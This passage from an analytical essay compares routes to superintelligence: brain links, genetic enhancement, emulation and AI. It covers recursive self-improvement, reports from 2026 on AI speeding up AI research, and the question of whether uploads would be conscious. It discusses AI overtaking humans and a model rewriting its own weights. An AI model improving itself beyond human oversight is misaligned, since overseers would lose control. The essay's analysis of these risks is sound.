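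A typical human neuron has around 2,000 synapses, so a million implanted cells could in principle form two billion. But all the outgoing synapses of one cell carry the same train of spikes, so the device would have at most a million independent channels.

### Linking one brain to another

An interface between two people would avoid the problem of writing software that a brain can use, since there would be a brain at each end. Erler and Müller report that both the American and Chinese militaries have considered such links for silent communication. Experiments so far have been very limited. In a 2018 experiment called BrainNet, two people watched a game similar to Tetris and decided whether a falling block should rotate. A third person could not see where the block had to land. Scalp electrodes read each sender's decision, and a magnetic coil conveyed it to the third person by making them see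 a flash of light or no flash. Five groups of three chose correctly about 81% of the time. Each sender passed on only one bit per decision, and saying "yes" or "no" would have been faster.

The brain's own wiring suggests that joining two minds would take a link with far more capacity than current implants have. The left and right halves of the brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres, which is nearly 200,000 times the number of electrodes in Neuralink's implant. Current devices have fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen guesses that an implant would need over a million to have a major effect on problem-solving. He thinks a link between two people might be useful with perhaps a hundredth as many, because each brain could do most of the processing itself.

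Adding more connections between two brains may not be enough to make them much more intelligent. Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy, and the patients' general intelligence usually changes little. If the two halves of a brain can lose most of the connections between them and still reason about as well, joining two complete brains might not improve reasoning much. The comparison isn't exact, because the two halves have much the same knowledge after years of working together, while two people could bring different expertise. But because two people's brains would have no shared code for that expertise, they would have to learn to interpret each other's signals before the link could carry anything that speech does not.

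## How fast each path could build on its own gains

A person or program that becomes more intelligent may also become better at finding ways to raise intelligence further. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each gain helps produce the next. A path with a modest first result could still lead to superintelligence if its loop were strong and quick enough.

### The proportionality thesis

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on the idea that a clever designer can build an even cleverer one. The underlying assumption, which Chalmers (2010) calls the proportionality thesis in *The Singularity*, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can build another that is 10% more intelligent again, and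 so on.

Chalmers mentions a hundred times human intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence. If each cycle raised intelligence by 10%, reaching that threshold would take 49 cycles, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. This is an illustration, because no test measures intelligence on a scale where "a hundred times" has a clear meaning. Chalmers acknowledges that the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

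The thesis would fail if intelligence had an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems were not better designers. It would also fail if returns diminished, so that a 10% gain led to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then be only about 21%, however many cycles followed.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks there is too little evidence for the thesis. Harris's *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* describes his objection to one of Chalmers's examples. In the example, Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he could design a computer, while the average person would have produced hardly anything important. Thorstad replies that a small difference may have mattered greatly at that point in history without mattering as much at every later stage. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they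 did not design the first computer. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system over a limited number of steps, but 49 consecutive steps is still a lot to infer from such examples.

The length of each cycle matters as much as the gain. With the same 10% gain every time, the 49 cycles would take:

| Length of one cycle | Time for 49 cycles |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 1,225 years |
| 5 years | 245 years |
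| 1 year | 49 years |
| 4 months | About 16 years |

A short cycle can make up for a small gain. An improvement of 1% every four months would more than double a capacity in 25 years, so a path with one cycle per 25-year generation would need a gain of over 100% to keep up. If a loop has diminishing returns, a shorter cycle would only bring it to its 21% limit sooner.

### How long a cycle takes

Enhanced children would take 20 to 25 years to grow up and train as researchers. Iterated selection could fit many rounds of genetic change into a short time in the laboratory, making the first gain larger. But the children would still have to grow up before they could improve the method, so it could be improved this way only four or five times a century.

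Genetically enhanced people also might not work on genetics. If many chose computer science instead, as Bostrom's article in The Conversation suggests, much of the gain from the slow genetic feedback loop would go into speeding up a different one.

An implant can help an adult without a 20-year wait, but each new version requires engineering, safety tests, approval and surgery. Going from Neuralink's thousand or so electrodes to the million that Benson-Tilsen thinks necessary would take three tenfold increases. If each took three to five years, together they would take 9 to 15 years and might produce a single large gain. The decoding software can improve much faster, but better decoding does not make the brain better at reasoning.

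The length of an emulation's cycle depends mainly on computing speed. Twenty-five subjective years would pass in about nine days at a thousandfold speed-up, or in five years at the fivefold speed-up that current hardware might allow.

Even an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human brain would often have to wait for the outside world. To test a learning rule on living neurons, for example, it would have to let the cells mature for one to three months, and one month would feel like 82 years. Copying a brain more accurately does not keep making the emulation more intelligent, so Chalmers expects emulations to contribute mainly by working quickly, or in large groups, on another route to superintelligence.

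AI built from scratch has had the shortest cycles so far. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task a system can complete with about a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, this length is growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. If that rate held, it would double in just under four months, and more than 75 times in the 25 years it takes to raise one human generation.

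Such a trend cannot simply be extended. Seventy-five doublings multiply a quantity by about 4 × 10²², so a system that started with one-hour tasks would end with tasks that take a person 4 × 10¹⁸ years, or about 300 million times the age of the universe. Long before then, developers would run short of money, chips and electricity, and testers would have no human completion times to compare with.

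The trend could slow much sooner. Part of the recent growth came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Developers could increase spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing.

Chalmers quotes an even more extreme extrapolation that Yudkowsky made in 1996. If computing speed doubles after every two years of a designer's work, and the designers run on the new computers, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on. Speed would become infinite after four years, which Chalmers notes is physically impossible. Chip factories would slow the process much earlier, since a designer who thinks twice as fast does not make a factory run twice as fast.

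### Could adults edit themselves?

Pearce hopes that "biohackers", living adults who repeatedly edit their own genes with AI's help, could avoid the wait for each new generation. Most wouldn't have to understand the details, because experts would build easy-to-use editing tools. Pearce contrasts gene editing with mind-altering drugs, whose effects wear off and so do not accumulate.

Pearce gives the example of mice with extra copies of a gene for NR2B, part of a receptor involved in learning. These mice learn better but are also more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the change might then add a variant of another gene, SCN9A, to dull the pain, but each correction could have side effects. Pearce admits that the number of things to consider grows quickly, but expects software to help.

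He also concedes that randomised trials would take decades because humans live so long, and that ethics committees would probably reject most of them. He answers that people will edit themselves without permission, much as enthusiasts now choose open-source software over a system that a large company controls.

Skipping the trials would shorten the cycle, but biohackers would lose most of the information they need to decide which edits to keep. Scores from two sittings of an IQ test differ by 8 points on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 if the differences follow a normal curve. Someone who edited only themselves could therefore not reliably detect a gain of less than about 20 points. To detect an average gain of one point, researchers would need roughly 800 edited people, plus 800 unedited ones because practice alone can raise scores on a second test.

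Simulation could replace some of the trials only if it could very accurately predict how a genetic change affects learning across a whole brain. The lack of reliable learning rules is already one of the main obstacles to emulation. An AI that could solve this problem would probably also be useful in AI research, where it could test a change in hours or days.

Adult biology limits the total gain as well as the speed. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling for editing adults is two or three standard deviations, which leaves little room for repeated improvements. Pearce hopes to get past these limits by growing new neurons and reshaping the skull to hold a larger brain, but neither has yet made any adult more intelligent. Chalmers expects any enhancement that keeps a biological core to run into limits of speed and brain structure, and suspects it would be "at best a first stage in an intelligence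 explosion".

Self-editing would still be quicker than waiting for a new generation. If it took a year to make an edit, learn to use the new ability and check for obvious harm, a person could complete about 25 cycles in a generation. That would be an advantage if each cycle reliably improved the person's abilities, but there is no evidence yet that even one would.

### AI research in late 2026

AI is the only one of these paths on which researchers have begun to measure a loop. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published figures on how often its AI agents complete research tasks by themselves. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) gives the estimated success rates:

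| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from its researchers changing which tasks they delegate. The results also vary by type of work. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models.

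People still supplied most of the main ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the first stage of training) credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the figures, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

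Some staff complained that the agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that needs close checking. Another staff member had no confidence that people would stay ahead much longer in generating ideas.

Anthropic said in May that its Claude models had written 80% of the company's merged code (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Code is only one part of research, so this does not mean that Claude did 80% of the work. METR tried to measure the effect on overall progress. Its team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

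METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The team was confident that faster growth in the amount of computing used to train models had not caused this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. If that share applied to the whole increase, scores would have grown about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

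Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress may have been slower on tasks without them.

Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews about a newer model than those behind most of the year's progress. Even so, the large gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests that employees overestimate the benefit, or that making individuals faster speeds up the research as a whole much less.

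Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Its investors might well welcome evidence of rapid progress, though this doesn't make the result wrong.

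Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say by exactly how much. He also reported METR's view that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

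### Is the loop self-sustaining?

A faster pace could be the start of a self-sustaining loop, or it could be a single boost from a useful tool. The difference depends on whether AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. A simple model is:

growth rate = *k* × *A*^(*p* − *q*)

Here *A* is the capability of AI, *k* is a constant, *p* describes how strongly capability raises research output, and *q* describes how strongly it raises the difficulty of the next improvement. Growth speeds up if *p* is larger than *q* and slows down if *p* is smaller. For example, if doubling capability doubles research output but makes the next 10% gain four times as hard to find, the growth rate halves.

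METR's results give some support to the faster case, since the team saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He adds that METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If well-informed people underestimated the acceleration over the last year, they could do so again.

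But a year of acceleration is a short record, and the history of computing suggests that *q* can be large. Harris reports that the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, so chip makers had to invest far more in research to keep doubling the capacity of their hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a roughly 33-million-fold increase. Performance on problems such as chess, Go and protein folding rose only linearly as hardware grew exponentially. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it.

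Computing power could also become the bottleneck. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether AI research can substitute more thinking for more computing. If the two are complements, meaning each is of limited use without the other, the loop will stall once researchers lack the chips to test their ideas. Suppose thinking and experiments each take half of a project's time. Making the thinking ten times faster, whether it is done by AIs or by emulations, would then shorten the project by 45%, and even infinitely fast thinking would only halve it.

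Smaller experiments show that current systems are far from a general self-improvement loop. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that changed some of its own 27 billion weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In its best session, accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Three smaller versions of the model either made no change or damaged themselves, and nobody is known to have repeated the experiment independently.

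*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the wider research, reports that some systems have kept useful changes and, in limited settings, become better at producing further ones. It finds no proof yet of self-improvement that reliably accelerates. Anthropic's evidence is a stronger sign that a loop has begun, but it concerns people and AI working together, and it is still unknown whether the loop could continue without people.

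### When each technology might arrive

The predictions below refer to different milestones, so they aren't directly comparable. Two of them come from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner and *AI-2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who all expected recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* cites both works.

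| Milestone | Date | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Full recursive self-improvement | Possibly 2027 | Mowshowitz |
| Superintelligence | 2027 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Superintelligence | By the end of the 2020s | Aschenbrenner |
| Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI's target |
| Artificial general intelligence | About 2029 (median) | *METR Time Horizons* |
| AI able to do most human professions | 50% chance by 2050 | Survey that Bostrom cited in 2014 |
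| Human-level AI | More likely than not by 2100 | Chalmers, in 2010 |
| First human brain emulation | Late 2040s | Schons |
| Genetic enhancement of living adults | Later this century | Pearce |

Early predictions about AI have a poor record. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky once predicted an intelligence explosion by 2021. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI before about 2040 would surprise him. Recent forecasts rest on better data, but those with the shortest timelines depend on extending a trend that has lasted only a year or two.

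Schons gives his emulation date an error margin of 20 to 50 years. The date also depends on researchers first emulating a much smaller brain, such as a fruit fly's. His cost estimate for a human emulation, tens of billions of dollars, could be ten times too low. Copying a particular person would probably take even longer.

Strong genetic enhancement has no similarly firm date because the method it needs for making eggs and sperm does not yet work in humans. Even if a clinic had created strongly enhanced embryos in 2026, the children would not be ready to do research until about 2046 to 2051. Each year of delay in developing the method makes those dates a year later.

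### Which should come first?

Bostrom would prefer to improve humans before anyone builds a superintelligent machine, and Benson-Tilsen makes a fuller case for this order in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He argues that building an AI that benefits people takes much more understanding than building one that causes havoc, so extra intelligence should help those trying to prevent a disaster more than those who might cause one. He also hopes that millions of brilliant people could cure diseases and create enough wealth to weaken the case for taking risks with AI.

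Benson-Tilsen also applies what Bostrom called the reversal test. If making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI, then making them more intelligent probably would, because it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest one. That conclusion may be right, but the test does not account for timing. A change that would make the world safer after 30 years could still increase the danger over the first 25.

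One objection is that many of the cleverest people would choose to build AI, as many do now. Benson-Tilsen accepts that they might, but replies that a society that steers its cleverest people into dangerous work has a serious problem, which more intelligence would help to solve. He also thinks that more intelligent developers would recognise the danger sooner. This is plausible for some of them, but others could recognise the danger and still build AI for the money and status.

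A more serious difficulty is that AI may arrive too soon. Suppose that the chance of AI overtaking humans is the same every year. The probability that it has not happened when the first enhanced children reach 25 is then:

- 28% if the yearly chance is 5%
- 7% if the yearly chance is 10%
- 0.4% if the yearly chance is 20%

Supporters of genetic enhancement reply that people are often too confident in forecasts that advanced AI will arrive very soon. Current AI systems need far more examples than people do to learn something new, and much of their skill may come from absorbing human writing. Faster coding would help little if progress required a new idea. These supporters therefore think it is reasonable to prepare for advanced AI taking decades, even if that is not the most likely outcome.

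They also argue that starting earlier has some value even if AI probably comes first. If AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the probability that it has not arrived is 12.9% after 40 years and 7.7% after 50. Having the enhanced generation ready at year 40 instead of year 50 would therefore raise the probability that it is ready before AI arrives by about 5 percentage points. With a 10% yearly chance, the benefit falls to about 1 point. These gains are small but could matter a great deal if human survival were at stake and the extra people could prevent a disaster.

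An international pause would make the case for genetic enhancement much stronger. It would give enhanced children time to grow up, and they might then find a safe way to end the pause. But the pause would have to last decades, including any years needed to perfect the genetic methods. Keeping so many governments and companies to an agreement for that long would be much harder than keeping them to it for a year or two.

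Faster methods for adults would avoid part of the wait, but they may take decades to develop, because researchers do not know which changes would help and each experiment could take months or years. Geneticists can instead learn from natural variation, without altering anyone first.

Emulation will probably come after AI, even though it would not require waiting for children to grow up. Schons expects AI to greatly speed up some parts of the work, but he doubts that these gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Software can trace neurons faster, but it cannot make tissue absorb chemicals or cells mature that much faster. Researchers would also want to test the entire method on a mouse before destroying a human brain. Even with superintelligent help, producing the first human emulation could take six months on very optimistic assumptions, and more realistically over a year.

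By then, AI would already be doing much of the work people might have wanted emulations for, and the chips needed for one emulation could run a thousand or more copies of a current AI system. Emulations might still be valuable for reasons other than cheap research, such as preserving a particular person. To get emulations first, developers would have to hold back AI while giving emulation research far more money than it receives today.

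In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. A slowdown of a year or two would give safety researchers more time to test new models, but it would last only 4% to 10% of a human generation. If AI had a 10% chance of overtaking humans each year, a two-year delay would raise the chance of the first enhanced children reaching 25 before then from about 7% to 9%.

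## Whether an upload would be conscious, and whether it would be you

Cheap AI would remove most of the reasons for wanting emulations, but it could not preserve a particular person. Whether an emulation could do so depends on whether the digital mind has any experience and whether it is the same person who was scanned. An upload could meet one of these conditions without the other. It might be a conscious new person who wrongly remembers being someone else, or it might carry on a dead person's plans and jokes without feeling anything.

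"Experience" here means consciousness in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's sense: there is something it is like to be a conscious being, but not to be a stone. The neuroscientist Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) distinguishes this from intelligence, which concerns what a system can do. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only intelligence, so an upload could be superintelligent whether or not it felt anything.

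### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalism is the view that a mind depends on what a system does, both internally and in its behaviour, and not on what it is made of. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) specifies a functional organisation by listing a system's components, the states each can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on inputs, and how outputs depend on them. Neurons could realise such an organisation, as could chips in principle. He argues that any system with the same organisation as a conscious brain, at a fine enough level, has the same experiences. If he is right, a good enough emulation of a conscious brain would be conscious.

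His argument begins by supposing the opposite, that a silicon copy of his brain, called Robot, would feel nothing.

1. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did. Tiny converters translate between chemical and digital signals.
2. They replace a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can communicate directly, so they need no converters between them.
3. They continue until chips have replaced every neuron. He behaves normally throughout and ends up as a copy of Robot.
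4. He had rich experiences at the start and, by assumption, has none at the end. His experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded.
5. Both are implausible, so the assumption is probably wrong and his experience remains.

If experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could switch it off, and putting the neuron back would switch it on again. Surgeons working in smaller steps could trace the change to a few molecules. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like this.

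To show what is wrong with fading, he imagines a man called Joe who is halfway through the procedure and watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink. He complains about a noise he barely hears. He reasons as well as ever, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Unlike some blind people who sincerely deny that they are blind, Joe has no damage to the processes that form his beliefs.

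The philosopher John Searle imagined a more frightening version, in which the patient knows he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's head could be having the horrified thoughts, because the remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done.

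This argument leaves open the possibility that chips produce different experiences, such as blue where a person sees red. Chalmers therefore adds a second thought experiment. If replacing the whole brain in stages turned red experiences into blue ones, at least one 10% step would have to make a difference large enough to notice. Surgeons could install the chips for that step as a backup circuit with a switch. Each time they flipped it, the colour the patient saw when looking at an apple would change. Yet he would not notice, however closely he watched, because the rest of his brain would receive exactly the same signals.

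Chalmers offers these as arguments about plausibility, not as proofs. He sees no point in performing the operation, because the chips guarantee that the patient would report no change. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a "chip test" for silicon consciousness, in which people have small parts of their brains replaced with chips and check for missing experiences. If the chips are perfect substitutes, these people would also report no change, whether or not any experiences were missing.

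An upload would also differ from Robot, which has one chip per neuron, because each of the upload's processors would handle millions of neurons. Chalmers addresses this difference by imagining the neurons replaced with tiny people who pass messages. The people gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until a single clerk does all the work. He thinks the whole system would still be conscious if it preserved the causal organisation, though the clerk would not have the system's experiences. This is much harder to believe than a conscious brain made of chips. Chalmers replies to similar doubts that a conscious mass of 10¹¹ neurons would seem just as unlikely if we didn't already know that brains are conscious.

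### Could a chip do a neuron's job?

Many critics reject the first step. Seth describes several ways a neuron's signalling depends on its chemistry. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by spreading through cell membranes, and the philosopher Rosa Cao argues that a chip would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some spikes may also protect the neuron that fires them from a build-up of harmful chemicals. If chips changed how the brain worked, the patient's behaviour could change too, and there would be less reason to expect his experience to stay the same.

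Chalmers anticipated this objection. His principle covers only systems that reproduce the brain's organisation, so it would remain true even if silicon could not reproduce it. But the argument would then give no reason to think that an upload would be conscious. Current models are not detailed enough to reproduce that organisation, since even those of the worm leave out its signalling peptides.

The philosopher Ned Block makes a different objection, that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. If experience depends on biology, it would fade during the operation, and people can fail to notice changes in their experience. In a survey for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Christian de Weerd reports that the argument has an "audience problem", because it mainly convinces people who already doubted that consciousness requires biology.

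*How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, by Mogensen, relies partly on the idea that consciousness has vague boundaries. There might be no exact number of chips at which experience ends, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. Vagueness alone does not defeat Chalmers's argument, because he allows for borderline cases. Chalmers objects that Joe would be rational and still badly mistaken. According to de Weerd, Mogensen adds that consciousness may depend on properties of the brain as a whole, which a neuron-by-neuron comparison could miss.

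### Pearce's argument from the unity of experience

Pearce thinks that even a perfect copy of the brain's wiring would fail if it ran on a digital computer. His argument has three premises:

1. Experience is unified. Different groups of neurons process an object's edges, colour and motion, yet a person sees one object in a single scene. Explaining how this happens is known as the binding problem.
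2. A collection of separate things does not become a subject of experience merely because its members interact. If 1.3 billion Chinese people held hands, no additional mind would appear.
3. A digital computer is a collection of separate, classical parts, meaning parts whose operation doesn't depend on quantum effects. This is true however many of them work at once.

He concludes that no digital computer has a subject of experience, whatever program it runs.

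The second premise is the most controversial. Pearce believes experience is the inner nature of the physical world, so even very simple matter may have a trace of it. He doesn't think this makes conscious computers more likely, because in his view a chip would contain only separate specks of experience, which he calls "mind dust".

If the premises ruled out conscious computers, they would seem to rule out conscious people too, because a brain also looks like a collection of separate parts. Pearce avoids this by concluding that the brain cannot be a purely classical system. A functionalist would instead reject the second premise and say that a brain's parts form one mind because of how they affect one another. People holding hands do not affect one another in anything like that way. Pearce replies that facts about connections, or about neurons firing together, do not explain why there is one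 experience instead of billions. He is right that nobody understands this, but that is not evidence that connected neurons cannot produce a single experience.

His own explanation relies on quantum mechanics, in which a system can be in a superposition, a single state that combines several possible states. He conjectures that neurons representing an object's edges, colour and motion briefly enter a superposition together. Because this is a single state, it could be the unified object that a person sees.

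The physicist Max Tegmark objects that the brain is too warm and noisy to sustain a quantum superposition for long. Contact with the surroundings destroys the useful relationships in a superposition, a process called decoherence. According to Pearce, Tegmark estimates that this takes about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds in the brain. A nerve impulse lasts about a trillion times longer, so the superposition would disappear before any neuron could respond to it.

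Pearce accepts this timescale for the sake of argument and denies that it is a problem. A film looks continuous although it consists of separate frames, and he suggests that the brain runs through 10¹³ or more quantum frames a second, which signals from the senses help to select. Critics say that such brief states would be random noise. In his 2024 slides *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, Pearce answers with quantum Darwinism, a theory in which the environment favours some quantum states over others. He thinks a similar process in the brain could select useful states.

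The comparison with film explains why nobody would notice the gaps between frames, but not how each frame gets its content. Light travels only 0.3 micrometres in 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, much less than the width of a neuron's cell body, so neurons centimetres apart could not influence one another within a single frame. Slower, more ordinary processes would have to coordinate them beforehand, and those processes might then be all the brain needs.

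Pearce also accepts that a computer's processor may contain brief superpositions, but dismisses them as noise that plays no part in its calculations. His argument therefore needs evidence that superpositions in the brain are different. He proposes looking for this evidence with an instrument that can detect brain superpositions in less than 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. If he is right, the structure of these superpositions should match what the person is seeing. No existing instrument can do this, and he concedes that for now the proposal is "little more than philosophical hand-waving".

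His conclusion applies to any classical computer, even one made of carbon, but a nonbiological quantum computer might one day be conscious. So even if his conjecture is correct, it rules out uploading only to the kinds of computer that people now expect to use.

### Integrated information and living systems

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, also treats unity as essential but does not require quantum effects. It measures how much more a system's parts constrain the system's past and future states together than they would separately. The measure depends on physical causes inside the hardware, not on the program. A conventional computer scores very low even while running a detailed brain emulation, because its circuits are not connected as the simulated neurons are. Under this theory, a brain of suitably connected chips could therefore count as conscious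 and Chalmers's clerk as unconscious.

If the theory is right, an upload would need neuromorphic hardware, with physical components arranged more like a brain, to be conscious. Critics object that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could get a high score for consciousness without doing anything intelligent. Supporters accept this consequence, but many other researchers consider it a good reason to reject the theory.

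According to biological naturalism, consciousness requires living matter. Searle originally used the term for the view that conscious states are higher-level properties of biological processes in the brain. Seth uses it for the claim that only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them.

Seth starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals. Some of these predictions concern the body and help keep it alive by regulating things such as blood pressure. He thinks this regulation explains why emotions feel good or bad. Single cells also maintain themselves, by continually rebuilding their own material. A brain therefore has no clear division between software and hardware, whereas a computer is designed with one and does not rebuild itself.

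Seth adds that simulating something is usually different from producing it, since nothing gets wet inside a computer simulating a rainstorm. A participant in the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really adds numbers. Seth's account allows for this, because addition is a computation. Neither example settles whether consciousness is more like rain or addition.

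Other replies question whether only living things have the properties Seth describes. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner argues that most of these properties might not be unique to life. A robot that repaired itself and managed its own energy supply, for instance, would share at least some of them. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and to unexpected abilities in very simple systems, and concludes that researchers are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what a conscious being can be made of.

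De Weerd notes that many biological naturalists are functionalists of a kind, who think the important functions involve finer biological details than a wiring diagram includes. For them, an emulation that represented each neuron with a few equations would not be enough. Some might accept a machine that carried out the relevant chemical and electrical processes in another material, while others doubt that any other material could do so.

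The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed a way to test some of these claims in animals. If consciousness requires warm blood, as the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey has suggested, then abilities that seem to indicate consciousness, such as quickly relearning which of two choices brings a reward, should appear only in warm-blooded species. The same test could not show whether consciousness requires metabolism, because every animal has a metabolism. Even a positive result for warm blood might be little evidence about machines. Humphrey thinks warm blood matters because it makes nerve signals faster and more stable, and a machine could have fast, stable signals without blood.

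Tom McClelland, another philosopher, recommends agnosticism. Experiments can show which processes accompany consciousness in humans and animals, but not why those processes produce it. Without that explanation, nobody can tell whether a digital version of them would produce consciousness too. De Weerd thinks it is too early to give up, because few researchers have worked out what biological naturalism predicts. McClelland's position still seems reasonable for anyone considering an upload today, and it is a reason not to destroy a healthy brain in the hope that the copy will be conscious.

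### Can a system be intelligent without experience?

Pearce also claims that a system without experience cannot be generally intelligent, which is easier to test. One of his reasons is that acting in an unfamiliar and fast-changing place requires a unified picture of it. The difficulties of people who, after brain damage, cannot see more than one object at a time or cannot see motion show how much human perception depends on combining information. He also says that a bumblebee easily outperforms robots in open, unstructured surroundings.

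Machine performance can refute this argument. Pearce holds that digital computers have no unified experience, so on his account any task they do well does not require it. Chess is one such task, and much of AI research now seems to be another. If robots learned to deal with unfamiliar places as well as people do, Pearce would lose his main example. The cases of brain damage show that a human brain needs to combine information, but not that the result has to be conscious in every kind of system.

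His other reason is that consciousness is part of nature, so an intelligence must be able to understand it to be fully general. He compares a system that cannot to a person who cannot grasp basic arithmetic. An unconscious AI could still study people's reports and brain activity, as colour-blind scientists can study colour vision. It might predict what someone would say about a red apple without knowing what red looks like. Whether that is a serious gap in its intelligence depends on how much weight first-hand knowledge deserves, which we cannot settle by testing its performance.

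In his 2024 slides, Pearce defines artificial general intelligence as software that performs at least as well as humans at most or all intellectual tasks. He classes it as "zombie intelligence" and reserves the term "full-spectrum superintelligence" for a combination of unconscious AI, implanted chips and enhanced biological minds. This claim is weaker than his earlier one because it allows unconscious software to surpass people at nearly everything. Machine performance also cannot refute it, since he has made experience part of the definition.

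Good performance cannot show that a machine is conscious either. A language model can describe pain convincingly because people have written about pain. De Weerd cites a name for this, the "gaming problem", which arises when a system reproduces the signs of consciousness without the structure that may be needed for it.

An emulation's reports would be somewhat better evidence, because they would come from a copy of the processes that make people talk about their experiences. Pearce himself argues that experience must affect behaviour, because otherwise nobody would mention it. If emulations have no experiences, their behaviour should therefore differ from ours, and he suspects it would.

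An emulation of an adult might talk about consciousness only because it had inherited memories of such conversations. A better test would be to raise an emulated infant without any mention of consciousness and see whether it began to wonder why it had experiences. If it did, Pearce would find this hard to explain, though it would not prove that the child felt anything.

### Scanning, copying and gradual replacement

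Suppose that uploads are conscious. The three main ways to make one seem to have different consequences for the original person. Destructive scanning preserves and slices the brain before the emulation starts. A future scanner might instead record a living brain without harming it, so the original person would live on alongside the emulation. In gradual replacement, tiny devices would take over from a living person's neurons a few at a time.

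Many people think they would survive gradual replacement but not destructive scanning. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that this makes no sense if both methods produce identical artificial brains. They compare each method with an imaginary third one, in which devices beside every neuron all take over at the same instant.

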